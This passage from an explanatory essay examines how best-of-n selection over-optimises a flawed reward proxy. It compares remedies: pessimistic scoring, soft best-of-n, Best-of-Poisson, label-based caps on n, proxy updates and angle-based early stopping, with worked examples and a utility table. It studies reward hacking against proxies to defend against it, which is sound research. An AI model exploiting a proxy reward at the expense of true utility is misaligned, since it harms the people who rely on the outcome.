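Pessimism reduced the fall at large n in all three tests. But on the two harder sets, the best method was to ignore the reward model and return the most typical answer, so much of the gain there may come from discarding a bad proxy rather than repairing it. Typicality is also a proxy, and it would fail on problems where the typical answer is wrong.

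The paper also proves that the method beats best-of-n by a margin that grows with n, under strong assumptions that include a linear reward. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 on pessimism and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. Choosing a good weight requires some labelled answers.

### Hedging and caps on n

A designer can also keep the original scores and select less strictly. Khalaf and colleagues study soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and returns one at random with probability proportional to e^(λÛ). As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n, and at λ = 0 the scores have no effect. They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, in which n is random and a single parameter sets its average. When scores are evenly spread, Best-of-Poisson closely approximates the ideal KL-penalised distribution.

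Randomness by itself doesn't repair the choice. On the proxy with a worthless top 1%, Best-of-Poisson has a maximum expected utility of 0.807, slightly below the 0.814 that ordinary best-of-n reaches at its best n. The benefit comes from tuning, and HedgeTune, the paper's tuning method, takes both true and proxy rewards as input.

Best-of-Tails, a 2026 method by Hsu and colleagues, doesn't need labels. As Gui and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is and uses the estimate to move between ordinary and pessimistic selection. It relies on the shape of the scores to show where the proxy fails. In Gui and colleagues' data, the spread of the top scores didn't show this, although they couldn't test Best-of-Tails itself.

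Gui and colleagues propose using labels to cap n only where selection is harmful. For each combination of task and reward model, they split the prompts in half. If the top four answers on one half were correct less often than average, they chose the best n on that half and applied it to the other half. Otherwise they left n at 32.

Across all 65 combinations, the cap raised the share of correct answers by 0.0085 compared with best-of-32. On the six combinations where the top answers were worse than average, it gained 0.0924, and those six account for nearly all of the overall improvement. A version of soft best-of-n gained almost as much, 0.0068 overall and 0.0916 on the six, so the exact rule matters little. For Starling 7B, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron 340B, the best n was 1, which means ignoring the reward model. The results for the cap don't cover pools larger than 32.

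### Changing the proxy or stopping early

If fixed proxies eventually do harm, another remedy is for people to update the proxy while the robot works, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. In Neth's example, where U = x + y and resources are limited, a robot that starts at (2, 2) and maximises x reaches (4, 2) before it begins to sacrifice y. If its designers then tell it to maximise y, U rises from 6 to its maximum of 6.64, where x and y are equal. After that, the robot keeps raising y at the expense of x, so the designers have to switch again. If they switch whenever either feature is 0.1 above its value there, U never falls more than 0.01 below that maximum. If they wait until the excess is 0.5, U falls by 0.27.

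The designers could also stop the robot at (4, 2) and accept a regret of 0.64. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) proposes a rule for when to stop, based on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Suppose that angle is at most θ, and the optimiser's next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. The step then makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the true reward's direction, so it can't lower U if φ + θ is at most 90°.

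In Neth's example, the angle θ between the directions of x and x + y is 45°. While the robot raises x without changing y, φ is 0° and the robot can continue safely. At (4, 2), the resource limit forces it to give up y for more x, initially four units of y for each unit of x, so φ jumps to 76°. The sum θ + φ is then 121°, so the rule stops the robot exactly where U peaks. If the designers knew only that θ was below 90°, the rule could guarantee very little, because it would have to stop the robot as soon as it left the proxy's direction.

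Neth objects that updating and early stopping require the same measurements that were missing when the proxy was chosen. Switching at the right moment requires knowing how x and y compare, and anyone who could measure both could have used x + y from the start. The stopping rule requires less information, but it still needs a limit on θ, which is information about U.

The objection is strongest where nobody can judge the results, as with difficult research plans, and weaker where measurement is possible but impractical to do every time. Designers may be able to check y once a week but not at every step, just as they can label a few hundred winners but not every candidate. Occasional checks work only if the robot can't do much damage between them, so slow optimisation and reversible actions make this remedy safer.

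### The price of caution

More cautious selection loses some of the benefit of a good proxy. The table compares a perfect ranking with the proxy whose top-scoring 1% of candidates are worthless, when true utility is otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Perfect ranking | Worthless top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
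| Quantilizer, q = 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.00 |

Compared with best-of-100, best-of-10 loses 0.08 if the ranking is perfect and gains 0.46 if the proxy has the defect. A designer who puts the chance of the defect above about 15% should therefore prefer best-of-10. The quantilizer with q = 0.14 does better than best-of-10 in both cases, but a designer would have to know roughly how large the defect was to choose that q.

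Cautious selection loses little here because U has a ceiling and most of the benefit comes from the first few draws. It loses much more when exceptional candidates are worth far more than good ones. If the chance of a true utility above x falls as 1/x³ and the ranking is perfect, the best of 1,000 candidates is worth about 4.6 times as much as the best of ten, on average. An investor looking for the rare company that grows a thousandfold would lose most of the return by selecting cautiously. A pessimistic rule would be most likely to reject that company because it is unusual.

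Labels can reduce this loss by showing where caution is unnecessary. In Gui and colleagues' experiment, the cap left n at 32 for reward models that showed no problem on the first half of the prompts, so selection with those models kept its full benefit. Without labels, designers have to apply the same caution to good and bad proxies.
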